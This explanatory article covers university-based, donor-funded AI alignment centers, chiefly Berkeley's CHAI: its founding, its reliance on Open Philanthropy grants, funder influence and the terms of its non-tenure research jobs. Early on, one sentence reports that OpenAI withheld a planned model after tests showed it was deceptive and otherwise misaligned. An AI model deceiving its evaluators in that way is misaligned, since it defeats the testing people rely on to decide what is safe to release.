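# Donor-Funded AI Alignment Centers Inside Universities

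## What a donor-funded alignment center inside a university is

A donor-funded alignment center is a university research unit that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) under human control and gets most of its money from philanthropists worried about AI's risks. The best documented example is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Such a center has its own director, staff and budget, but only the university can grant degrees and tenure.

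AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, even when they state it badly or incompletely. CHAI's *About* argues that this is needed because people cannot predict the solutions a highly capable system will find, so some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

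### Three homes for alignment research

Outside companies and governments, alignment research takes place in three main settings. One is a university-hosted center such as CHAI. Another is the department group, made up of one professor's students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate). The professor pays them from his or her own grants and gifts. Max Kleiman-Weiner runs such a group at the University of Washington. In the Computational Minds and Machines Lab's *Join The Lab*, he asks doctoral applicants interested in AI alignment, among other subjects, to mention him when they apply.

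The remaining home is the independent nonprofit, a research charity outside any university with its own employees and board. FAR.AI, also in Berkeley, recruits scientists in its own name, as in its job advertisement *Research Scientist*. Another is the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano. It is working on a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail completely, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026).

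| | University-hosted center | Department group | Independent nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The university, sometimes with help from an outside charity | The university | The nonprofit |
| Who admits doctoral students | The university's degree programs | The university's degree programs | Nobody; it can only take on students whom a university has admitted |
| Who can close it | The university; a donor can withdraw the money | The professor, by leaving or changing subject | Its board |
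| Who pays | Mainly donors, on top of what the university provides | The professor's own grants and gifts, on top of what the university provides | Donors and any other funders it finds |

CHAI's paperwork suggests that the center has no legal existence apart from the university, in which case only the university could formally close it. CHAI's *Privacy Policy*, which dates from 2018, names the Regents of the University of California, the university's governing board, as legally responsible for personal data. CHAI's *Donate* directs checks to the UC Berkeley Foundation, with the center's name on the memo line. A donor who stops giving can still leave a center without staff, even if it formally remains open.

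A professor can belong to a center and run a department group at the same time. Anca Dragan was one of CHAI's founding investigators and also runs the InterACT Lab in her department at Berkeley. Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate, has his own lab there too. CHAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has also funded both labs. Comparing CHAI with these labs therefore means comparing groups that share people and a donor.

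### How CHAI began and who belongs to it

CHAI announced its launch on August 29, 2016, in *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell was already well known as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) reported that the money would come primarily from a single Open Philanthropy grant of about $5.6 million over five years. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), and added that, as it understood, Russell would not plan to announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding. On that account, the center's existence depended on the donation.

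Russell's seven founding colleagues were already professors: Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. The grant gave them a common name, a budget and a reason to recruit students and postdocs to the same subject, but it did not create any professorships.

Four years later, Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, described a center with its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. He counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them doctoral students) and 5 staff, besides many undergraduates and interns. His list of specific research outputs left out the work of the Michigan and Cornell groups, so dividing the number of listed papers by the center's headcount could easily give a misleading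 figure. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, noted that the Berkeley part of CHAI sits inside the larger Berkeley AI Research Lab on the same campus. In the year that report covers, the center added three postdocs, four affiliate faculty and two graduate students.

In September 2026 CHAI's staff page, *Our People*, listed 10 faculty, 30 affiliates, 21 graduate students, 13 interns, 7 research fellows (mostly postdocs), 6 other researchers and 3 staff. That makes 90 people, excluding two affiliated graduate students from other universities. The total is a poor guide to how many people CHAI employs. Forty of the 90 are faculty or affiliates, including philosophers, sociologists, a legal scholar and a science writer, and nearly all of them must earn their living outside CHAI. Among the other 50, Andrew Critch works at CHAI part-time and spends most of his time running a company.

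Several entries are also years out of date. Tania Lombrozo's biography gives her Berkeley title and describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. The entry for one researcher listed as "current" describes her work at CHAI in the past tense. Comparing the list with the 2020 figures would suggest that the number of affiliates had multiplied while the staff shrank from five to three. Outdated entries make any such trend doubtful, and affiliates are the easiest people to leave on a list after they stop being involved.

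### What the university provides and what the donor buys

The university pays the professors and controls admission to the doctorate. CHAI, as an organization, has no say in admissions. In *Work With Us*, it tells prospective students to apply directly to a Berkeley graduate program and says it cannot review their applications. Its professors can supervise students once the university admits them. Berkeley also provides offices and its name, and the name probably matters a good deal to a young field. In 2016, Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish AI safety as part of mainstream machine learning.

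Donors pay for most of what happens around the professors: students, postdocs, research scientists (full-time researchers beyond the postdoc stage who have no professorship), administrative staff and events. In 2019, for example, a supplementary award went to graduate student and postdoc research, according to Open Philanthropy. But one doctoral student on CHAI's list holds a US defense fellowship and another has a fellowship from the field of cooperative AI, so they cost the center's donors less than a headcount would suggest. The government has also paid for at least one event. In October 2022, when the center was six years old, it held a workshop for 51 people with funds from the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of computer science. Russell called it the center's first government-funded workshop.

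Some donor money supports CHAI without appearing in Berkeley's accounts. It goes through a support organization, an outside charity that hires people or buys things for a university center. CHAI's is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which employs Russell's executive assistant, one of the three staff on the 2026 list. Open Philanthropy has also funded BERI's collaboration with the center to provide CHAI's interns with stipends, software and computing time.

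Most of the jobs that donors pay for run on soft money, meaning time-limited gifts or grants, and last only as long as that funding does. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a January 2026 advertisement for a scientist at CHAI. The scientist would do much of what a junior professor does, including leading several projects, setting research directions and mentoring doctoral students, for a base salary of $124,200 to $156,000. But the appointment was for one year, with a possible extension "depending on performance and continuation of appropriate funding," so a good scientist could lose the post because a donor had changed its priorities. CHAI's postdoctoral fellowships are funded for two years and can be renewed up to three.

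With an endowment, the university instead invests the donation and spends only the income, so the post can outlast the donor's interest in it. *Support HAI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, lists a minimum gift of $2 million for an endowment whose income supports one graduate student. If such a fund pays out 4 percent a year, $2 million yields $80,000 annually, and funding the lowest salary in Berkeley's advertisement would take about $3.1 million, before benefits and other costs. The same $3.1 million, spent directly, would pay that salary for 25 years or pay five such scientists for five years, which helps to explain why a donor who thinks the problem is urgent may prefer soft money.

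A gift supports a broad purpose rather than a particular piece of work, so the center can usually move the money between students, staff and events. A grant in the strict sense pays for a stated project under an agreed budget, and the university must report to the funder on the work and the spending. Donors and centers don't always use the words this way, so the label alone doesn't show how freely a center could spend an award. Open Philanthropy called its 2016 award to CHAI a grant, while Russell wrote in 2020 that the center's primary support came as gifts, presumably including the same money. Open Philanthropy has itself described its support for Dragan's lab as a gift and its support for Steinhardt's as a grant.

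### Added output and the evidence for it

Whether a center was worth its cost depends on its added output, meaning the research or training that would not have happened without it. This can be much smaller than its members' total output. If a tenured professor joins a center and then writes a paper she would have written anyway, on the same salary and with the same students, the paper goes on the center's list of publications even though the center added nothing to it.

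Russell listed the first paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among CHAI's outputs. The paper gives a mathematical account of a machine that has to learn a person's goals while helping that person. Russell wrote it with Abbeel, Dragan and their student Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The meeting was in December, little more than three months after the center's launch, so they must have done most of the work before the center had money to spend. Russell also had funds from three other sources when Open Philanthropy made its decision, and some of his research would have continued without its grant.

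The case for added output is stronger with people whom the professors could not otherwise have hired, such as a research scientist on donor money. Even there, one has to ask what the scientist would have done instead. If the alternative was similar work at FAR.AI, the center changed the address on the paper and perhaps the quality of the supervision; if it was a career in advertising software, the center added nearly everything that the scientist went on to do in alignment. Open Philanthropy made its original case in these terms. It expected more researchers to end up in AI safety than otherwise would have, and it thought that people already in the field might give it more of their time. Nobody can observe the world in which CHAI never opened, so every estimate of its added output rests on indirect evidence, and each kind of evidence has a bias of its own:

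- Grant records come from the donor and leave out what other donors gave. Berkeley staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's pages on its 2016 and 2019 awards before publication.
- Staff lists lag behind events and mix employees with people who have only lent their names.
- Employment rules and job advertisements give the terms on offer, and say little about how long anyone stayed.
- Case histories favor centers that closed or quarreled in public, and often come from insiders.
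- Research papers show what a team found, but seldom who paid for which part of it.
- Career records favor former members whose later jobs reflect well on the center.
- Publication counts depend on attribution, the rule for crediting a paper whose authors belong to several organizations.
- Outside judgments borrow from one another. In Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the first reason that this adviser to philanthropists gives for recommending CHAI is that Open Philanthropy, its research partner, recommends it.

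## What the grant records show about reliance on one funder

Public records show about $18.7 million in donations to CHAI since 2016, about 95 percent of it from Open Philanthropy. After the launch grant of August 2016, Open Philanthropy added a small supplement in 2019 and then a renewal more than twice the size of the launch grant. It expected the renewal to let CHAI expand its research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so the two names stand for one source of money.

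CHAI's second-largest known donor is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applications on behalf of funders such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CHAI (2020) announced SFF's $799,000 gift a month before the renewal. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) adds two much smaller sums. The figure for Effective Altruism Funds comes from *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, which is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good.

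| Donor | Date | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.1 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | December 2020 | $799,000 | Not stated | |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $11,955,246 (amount updated April 2024) | 5 years | $2.4 million |
| Founders Pledge | Spring 2021 | $2,330 | Not stated | |
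| Donors through CHAI's website | Spring 2021 | $17,746 | Not stated | |
| Effective Altruism Funds | By June 2022 | Over $120,000 | Not stated | |

The sources differ slightly. The EA Forum entry puts Open Philanthropy's total at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022, but its three awards now total $17.7 million. The difference suggests Open Philanthropy raised the 2021 grant by about $600,000 when it updated the amount in April 2024. The same entry puts SFF's support at nearly $780,000, slightly less than the single gift that CHAI announced. The table probably also misses some small donations, since CHAI published the amounts given through its website for only one season.

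According to Open Philanthropy, Russell estimated in 2016 that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The launch grant averaged less per year than his first-year estimate, and the renewal averaged about a third of the $7 million. So CHAI relied on a donor that funded a much smaller center than Russell, its director, thought possible. The records don't show whether he asked for more money or could have found enough suitable people to hire with it. They also don't list yearly payments, so spending may have been well above the average in some years and below it in others.

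It is hard to tell how much the center grew after its main grant doubled. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) gives the same headcount as in 2020, although it also reports eight new affiliates and eight new graduate students since then. Russell or his staff evidently copied the old figures.

### How the share depends on what one counts

The largest-funder share is the biggest funder's money divided by all the money counted. As of June 2022, the three funders in the EA Forum entry had given or promised CHAI about $18.0 million. Open Philanthropy accounted for $17.1 million of that, a largest-funder share of 95 percent. SFF supplied most of the rest, bringing the two donors' combined share to more than 99 percent.

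Russell also had his own research funding when the center opened. Open Philanthropy put it at about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Adding this $2.1 million lowers the share to 85 percent. But the money was for research by Russell and his students, and he had already committed most of it or soon would, so little of it could have paid for a new center.

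| What one counts | Open Philanthropy's money | All money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three funders listed in June 2022 | $17.1 million | $18.0 million | 95% |
| The same, plus awards to BERI for work with CHAI | $18.5 million | $19.6 million | 94% |
| The three funders, plus Russell's other money in 2016 | $17.1 million | $20.1 million | 85% |
| The same, plus an assumed $10.8 million in professors' federal grants | $17.1 million | $30.9 million | 55% |

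Including the money that went through BERI, CHAI's support organization, makes almost no difference to CHAI's reliance on Open Philanthropy, which gave most of that money too. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 for this work in 2017 and two more awards in 2019, the larger for $705,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. SFF gave BERI another $247,000.

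Counting federal grants could make Open Philanthropy's share much smaller. CHAI's investigators run their own groups, and the center's accounts would not normally include what the government pays those groups. Nobody has published the total for all of them, so the last row of the table uses an invented one, based on nine investigators each bringing in $200,000 a year for six years. Even that modest amount lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 55 percent. In 2016 Russell applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant to the center of $7 million to $10 million over ten years. An award of $7 million would have reduced the share from the table's 85 percent to 63 percent. He probably did not get the grant, since he wrote in 2022 that CHAI's primary support still came as gifts.

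A count that includes the professors' own funding must also include what Open Philanthropy gives them directly, which raises Open Philanthropy's share again. Another borderline case is a Kavli Center at Berkeley, which Russell was about to lead as its first director around 2021. It would engage the public on the ethics of science, with AI among its first three subjects. None of CHAI's totals include the Kavli money, even though it would support related work under the same director.

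The 95 percent figure is the better guide to who would lose a job if Open Philanthropy withdrew, because donations pay for the jobs at risk. But even 85 percent probably overstates how much of the members' research would stop, since the professors would keep their salaries and their other grants.

### How one funder could influence a center

When one funder provides a high share of a center's money, losing that funder could do the center a lot of damage. The share alone doesn't show whether the funder also changes what the center does while it stays, and there is little evidence about this for CHAI.

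Researchers who need a donor's money may choose topics to please that donor. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published a list of topics that the new center, CHAI, "may focus on." They included how a machine could learn people's values from text and video, how to give it goals that depend on loosely defined words such as "health" and "death," and how to trade off the interests of different people. But CHAI soon went beyond these topics. By 2022, Russell had reported on attacks against systems that learn by trial and error, a study with the World Economic Forum on the future of work, and research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and news articles people see. Jonathan Stray joined the staff full-time that year to work on recommender systems.

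Open Philanthropy was interested in catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so Stray's subject is some evidence that it did not hold the center to a narrow agenda. The evidence is not conclusive, because the records do not match projects to gifts and another donor may have paid for his work. CHAI also changed its plans for its own reasons. Its researchers had tried to work out all the ways AI could threaten human existence, and they concluded that the field had neglected the dangers of many independent AI systems interacting. Russell expected this subject to become a significant part of the center's agenda. It was not on the 2016 list, although a donor worried about catastrophe would have had little reason to object to it.

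Funders' preferences are easier to document when they choose whom to support. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he already cared about the same risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its funders' priorities play "a guiding role," though its assessors are free to support other work. A director who already agrees with a donor will study what the donor likes without any pressure, so a match between CHAI's papers and Open Philanthropy's interests would not show that the money had changed the research. A project that CHAI dropped after a conversation with its funder would be better evidence, but neither the grant pages nor CHAI's progress reports mention one.

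Self-censorship would be even harder to detect. A researcher might avoid criticizing Open Philanthropy, the other organizations it funds or its view of AI risk without anyone outside the center knowing. This is plausible at CHAI, but no documented evidence supports it. The official documents are very unlikely to provide any, because Berkeley staff reviewed the grant pages before publication and CHAI's donors are an obvious audience for its progress reports.

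Russell himself does not seem timid. In the spring of 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and defended it in interviews with CNN, the *Beijing News* and many other outlets, which he listed in that year's report. But he has tenure, and a donor that worries about AI is unlikely to object to a call for caution. A harder test would be whether a postdoc funded by the donor felt able to publish an argument that the donor was wrong about AI risk.

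The renewal date can affect hiring even if everyone behaves well. A doctoral student who started in August 2018, two years into the five-year launch grant, would have had three years of grant funding left. If the doctorate took six years, the student would have needed three more years of support after the grant ended. At an assumed $80,000 a year, that is $240,000 that the grant did not cover when the student arrived. Even a student who started on the grant's first day would need a sixth year of funding from elsewhere. A two-year postdoc fits within the grant if it begins by the end of the third year.

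For the student who started in 2018, the renewal came about seven months before the launch grant was due to end and could have paid for the remaining three years. A student who started in August 2023 was in a weaker position, because the 2021 grant had less than two and a half years left and a six-year doctorate would last until 2029. Such students may be able to stay after a grant ends by teaching, winning a fellowship or joining a project that their supervisor has other money for. But teaching takes time away from research, and the other project may have little to do with alignment.

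Some documented evidence suggests that funding dates matter to recruitment. When Open Philanthropy made the launch grant, it expected long-term support to make it easier for Russell to recruit. The funding condition in Berkeley's January 2026 job advertisement also suggests a link. The student numbers are harder to interpret. CHAI gained eight graduate students in the 18 months from July 2020, a period that includes the renewal, and only two in the year to spring 2023. This is consistent with professors taking on more students when they had just secured five years of money. However, the first period probably covers two autumn intakes and the second only one, so the fall is from about four students per intake to two, which one professor's sabbatical could explain.

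A donor's conduct may also harm a center. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, is the obvious example in this field because its founder had been a major donor to AI safety. Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that AI Impacts, a small research group outside the universities, had expected the FTX Future Fund to pay for a survey of AI experts and never received the money. That was a financial loss, and it does not show that the connection hurt the group's reputation. CHAI's known donors do not include FTX. The only support for reputational harm to CHAI is the plausible argument that a scandal at Open Philanthropy would damage the center's reputation because the two are so closely tied.

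A donor's reputation can also help a center, as it did when Founders Pledge recommended CHAI. The visible effect on CHAI's income was tiny. The $2,330 from Founders Pledge in spring 2021 would have covered about eight hours of the center's spending at the average rate of the 2021 grant. But donors who followed the recommendation may have given directly, in which case their money would not appear under Founders Pledge's name.

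The most serious risk is probably that the funder loses interest. CHAI's funding instead grew up to 2024, with the yearly average doubling in 2021 and then apparently rising again. But a funder that likes a center's researchers can also fund them outside it. According to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, Open Philanthropy gave Dragan's lab $775,000 in February 2025. Open Philanthropy has also awarded $2,587,634 over three years for computing in Steinhardt's lab. It has given other Berkeley researchers $739,866 for a test of AI systems on software engineering and $100,000 for a summer course on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

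Together these four awards come to $4.2 million. They may only have added to the support for AI safety at Berkeley, and nothing on record shows that they replaced money for CHAI. Still, they show that if the funder came to prefer individual labs, the risk would fall on scientists whose jobs depend on the center. Those scientists would have to find a new employer, while a professor could apply for the next grant under her own name.

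### Reasons to accept the dependence

Without one large donor, there probably would have been no center in 2016. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who would consider giving substantial money in the near future, and it decided not to wait for the National Science Foundation's answer to Russell's application. A funder has some interest in describing its own grant as indispensable, but Russell's other funding was consistent with this account, since it came to only $2.1 million and was mostly committed already. The largest known gift from anyone else, a later $799,000 from SFF, equaled about four months of the 2021 grant at its average rate.

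Five years is also long for a research grant. Many US government research grants last about three years, which is too short for a doctorate and leaves less time before the next application. But donors do not always offer longer terms than the government. The National Science Foundation grant that Russell had applied for would have run for ten years, the same as his Leverhulme money.

Independent nonprofits often depend on the same donors. At the end of 2022, Stewart and Grace thanked Tallinn, who had recently given AI Impacts $546,000 through SFF, and Open Philanthropy, which had recently given it $364,893. CHAI's two largest donors had thus supported AI Impacts too. Tallinn gave 60 percent of the total from these two grants, well below Open Philanthropy's 95 percent share at CHAI. But Open Philanthropy's grant to AI Impacts was for three months of support, so AI Impacts had much less time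 than CHAI before it needed money again, despite its more even split. Relying less on one funder does not make a job secure if all the grants are short.

By 2025 a successful nonprofit could attract several large funders at once. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments that year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and SFF. We can't tell whether FAR.AI depended less on its largest funder than CHAI did without knowing how much each funder committed. Still, having several willing funders in the field weakens one defense of CHAI's position. A lack of alternatives was a good reason to open a center with one donor in 2016, but it would be a much weaker reason to rely on one donor ten years later.

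### The 2026 renewal and other sources of money

The 2021 grant was due to end around January 2026. As of October 2026, no public record of a second renewal has been found, nor any announcement that Coefficient Giving had decided against one. This is weak evidence either way, because funders may publish a grant long after agreeing to it and seldom announce refusals.

CHAI has not closed. CHAI's *Our Research* describes a working laboratory that develops theory, runs experiments and advises on policy, and it does not mention a change in funding. Berkeley was also advertising the research scientist's post in the month the grant was due to end. Coefficient Giving may already have agreed to continue its funding, CHAI may have found other donors, or the center may have had money left over. If a tenth of the 2021 grant remained and the funder let CHAI keep it, the center would have had about $1.2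 million, enough to pay the top advertised salary for more than seven years, excluding benefits. The post was offered for only one year, which suggests that longer-term money was uncertain, although universities often make one-year appointments as a matter of routine.

If CHAI needed new funders, it had more options than in 2016. One was the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI's contribution in February 2026 brought the fund to more than £27 million, or about $34 million. Individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The largest of these awards would match about six months of funding from CHAI's 2021 grant. OpenAI said that its money would not influence the choice of projects, but some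 researchers may be no more comfortable taking money from a company whose products they study than from a single philanthropist.

Private foundations were also approaching professors. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a March 2026 seminar at which Ohio State University introduced its faculty to grants from Coefficient Giving and from Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy. Both might be new funders for a professor at Ohio State, but CHAI already depends on Coefficient Giving, so only a grant from Schmidt Sciences would reduce that dependence.

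The largest new program covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for work on emerging technology and security, with universities among the institutions it would support. That is $20 million a year, more than eight times the annual average of CHAI's 2021 grant. But the program's AI work concentrates on protecting infrastructure, reducing security risks and helping governments write rules, so a center that studies how machines learn human preferences would not fit easily.

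The University of Virginia's School of Data Science reported in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* that Stephen Turner and his colleagues received the grant to examine whether AI systems' scores on standard tests reflect what they can do in real biology laboratories. The $3.4 million is more than CHAI's 2021 grant averages per year, but it pays for the study of one question.

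Replacing a broad gift with awards of this kind would take a lot of work. If Coefficient Giving kept contributing at its 2021 level, CHAI would need about $2.4 million a year from other funders to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half. That is nearly two of the Alignment Project's largest typical awards every year, and CHAI would have to apply for them. Project money is also less useful for keeping an experienced scientist employed between projects or letting a student change subject when the first idea fails.

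## What staff lists and employment rules show about jobs outside the tenure track

A donor can pay for a scientist at CHAI, but the University of California (UC), which includes Berkeley, decides what kind of job that scientist has. A tenure line is a professorship that the university itself commits to fund and that is or can become permanent. Full-time researchers without one usually work as postdocs or in one of three job series: specialist, project scientist or professional researcher. Each series has ranks, such as assistant and associate, and each rank has numbered pay steps.

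These jobs existed long before donors became interested in AI safety. The University of California's *RA — Academic Researchers* gives a combined total of about 4,861 people in the three series and coordinators of public programs. Very few of them work at CHAI.

### What each kind of job allows

Of the jobs outside the tenure track, professional researcher is the most similar to professor. The University of California's *Appointment and Promotion* (2003), a chapter of its academic personnel manual, requires professional researchers to do independent research of the standard expected of a professor, and reviewers judge their promotions just as strictly. With the campus's approval, they can serve as a grant's principal investigator, the person responsible for the funded work.

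Project scientists also need a doctorate, but they ordinarily work under a professor or a professional researcher. The University of California's *Appointment and Promotion* (2003), the manual's chapter on project scientists, does not require them to do independent research, and they do not usually lead grants. Specialists bring a particular skill or body of knowledge. The university's *Appointment and Promotion* (2015) allows some specialists to lead grants, although UCLA's *Appendix 23 Specialist Series* states that they generally work under someone else's direction.

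| Post | Qualification normally needed | Length of one appointment | Limit on total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | Doctorate | At least 2 years at first, then normally at least 1 | 5 years, counting similar posts elsewhere; 6 in unusual cases |
| Specialist | From a bachelor's degree at the junior rank to the field's highest degree or ten years' experience at the top | Normally up to 1 year at the junior rank, 2 at the middle ranks, 3 or more at the top | None in the manual |
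| Project scientist | Doctorate or equivalent | Usually up to 2 years, or 3 at the top rank | 8 years at the assistant rank on some campuses |
| Professional researcher | Doctorate or equivalent | Usually up to 2 years, or 3 at the top rank | 8 years at the assistant rank |

None of the three research series includes teaching. Their members have no tenure or sabbaticals and do not belong to the Academic Senate, through which UC professors help run the university. A CHAI scientist can therefore mentor a doctoral student day to day, but a professor normally has to be the formal supervisor.

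Union contracts now govern most of these jobs and add minimum appointment lengths to the manual's maximums. UC Santa Barbara's *General Information* says that a researcher's reappointments must last at least one year until the first review for advancement. After that, they must last at least the normal time between reviews, which is two years for an assistant professional researcher. UC Merced's *Academic Researcher Training* (2020) gave the same rule under an earlier contract, but allowed reappointments shorter than one year if the work or funding would run out sooner.

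Even during a two-year appointment, the university can lay researchers off for lack of money or work, or because the program's needs have changed. If it lets an appointment expire instead, it owes no further notice until the researcher has worked at least half-time for eight consecutive years. Someone who had spent six years at CHAI could therefore get no warning beyond the end date in the appointment letter.

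Postdocs have a similar gap in their protection. The University of California's *Postdoctoral Scholars (PX)* (2022) sets a two-year minimum for the first appointment but lets the university release a postdoc on the first anniversary with 30 days' written notice, so only the first year is reasonably secure.

Reviewers deciding whether to promote a specialist may consider only the person's achievements, not whether money is available. A specialist could therefore win a promotion and lose the job for lack of funding in the same year. Specialists now have more room to advance within the top rank, which has nine steps in UC Santa Barbara's *Specialist Series* (2026), compared with five in the 2015 manual.

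Raises also make each job more expensive while a gift stays the same size. The University of California's *Academic Researchers (RA)* (2022) provides for raises of 4.5 percent in July 2023, 3.5 percent in each of the next three Julys, and 4 percent in July 2027. A salary of $100,000 in June 2023 would be about $115,900 after the July 2026 raise, even without a promotion. Both this contract and the one for postdocs expire in September 2027, and the University of California reported in mid-2026 that it was not yet negotiating a new agreement for postdocs.

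### Who holds these jobs at CHAI

CHAI listed 90 people in September 2026. The 16 who were not faculty, affiliates, students or interns were three scientists, one research engineer, two research associates, seven research fellows and three administrators. One of the scientists works part-time, so at most two people on the list were full-time scientists without a professorship, or three counting the engineer.

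The titles on the list do not show which job series people belong to. CHAI lists Jonathan Stray as a "senior scientist," for example, but the union contract has no such title. Centers often give people a public title that differs from their payroll title, and only the payroll title determines the terms of employment.

The part-time scientist is Andrew Critch, a mathematician whose company is Encultured AI. He also supports BERI, CHAI's support organization, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of its donors. University rules allow professional researchers and project scientists to work part-time or without a salary, so readers can't tell from Critch's title how much CHAI pays him, if anything. CHAI gets an experienced researcher for less than a full-time salary. His roles also show that legally separate organizations around CHAI share people.

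Stray arrived as a visiting scholar in April 2021. A visiting scholar is not necessarily on the center's payroll; another visitor that year, Anni Hellman, came during a sabbatical from the European Commission. Russell gave two dates for when Stray became full-time. In one account, CHAI hired him as a full-time senior scientist in August 2022, four months after the date on Russell's report. In the other, he joined full-time in April 2022 as a specialist in recommender systems. April is more plausible, though the August date may refer to a planned change of title or have the wrong year.

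The specialist series would suit Stray's background. He has two master's degrees and worked as a journalist, an editor and a graphics software developer, but his CHAI biography does not mention a doctorate. Professional researchers and project scientists normally need one, while specialists can qualify through experience. Without the specialist series, CHAI would have needed an exception to hire him for a senior research job.

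A center can keep someone on after a postdoc. CHAI, for example, first took on Justin Svegliato as a postdoc under Russell and now lists him as a research scientist. Its research engineer, Ian Baker, works with Stray and has more than two decades of software experience. Its two research associates, Julia Morris and Livia Morris, have worked on making AI policy and legislation easier to follow.

Five of the seven research fellows describe themselves as postdocs at CHAI. Of the other two, Brian Judge is a political scientist with a policy fellowship, and George Obaido is at UC San Diego, according to his biography. The administrators are executive director Mark Nitzberg, assistant director Sarah Otis, and Russell's assistant. Nitzberg also runs strategic outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab.

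### Why donors pay for such jobs, and what can go wrong

A scientist paid from donations can spend the whole week on research, while a professor also has to teach, sit on committees and advise students. The donor does not have to persuade the university to create a professorship. These jobs also suit necessary work that would not earn anyone a doctorate. In September 2025, UC Berkeley's *Assistant Specialist* (2025) invited applications to help CHAI with a book on the risk of human extinction from AI. The job involved searching the scientific literature, finding historical sources and checking facts, including claims made by AI research tools.

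Another reason is that doctoral students leave when they finish, taking with them much of what they know about a project's software and failed experiments. An engineer such as Baker can maintain the software and teach each new group of students how to use it. Open Philanthropy funded engineers at CHAI, evidently because it saw a need for this.

Staff experience helps a center only as long as the staff stay. Russell reported that two research engineers, Steven Wang and Cody Wild, and an operations assistant were leaving or had left during the 18 months to the end of 2021. CHAI had about five staff at the time. It is unclear whether that number included all three, but three departures would be a lot for such a small group. Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran the center's research partnerships, stayed from 2019 to 2021. These departures weaken the argument that staff retain knowledge that is lost when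 students leave. They do not show that the jobs were bad, since people in their twenties often move on from a first research job.

A less obvious problem is that postdocs can depend on one professor. All five fellows who describe themselves as CHAI postdocs name Russell as their mentor, supervisor or the person they work with. CHAI's fellowship page says postdocs can also work with Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, so they are not formally tied to Russell, but his retirement or a long absence would leave most of the center's postdocs without their main sponsor. Russell took his first degree in 1982, so retirement is a realistic possibility.

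A sponsor matters more to a scientist than to a professor. If a project scientist falls out with the professor who leads the grant, she may have to find a new supervisor and new funding within Berkeley, or leave. A professional researcher with her own grant has a better chance of staying. However, the university can write funding requirements into a researcher's appointment letter, so that independence may come with an obligation to raise money.

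Department groups face many of the same difficulties because they hire for the same kinds of jobs. Another UC Berkeley advertisement sought a researcher with a doctorate and extensive experience in AI safety and security. The contact was Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, and the job was under the same union contract as CHAI's researchers. So a professor can hire an experienced scientist without a center, though a center helps, mainly by bringing in enough unrestricted money to pay for one.

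### Whether the jobs suit long theoretical work

Some alignment questions may take years of mathematical work before anyone knows whether the approach is any good. The duties of CHAI's fellows suit this work much better than their contracts do. A job with no teaching seems ideal for it, and CHAI says its fellows have "considerable freedom" to choose their projects.

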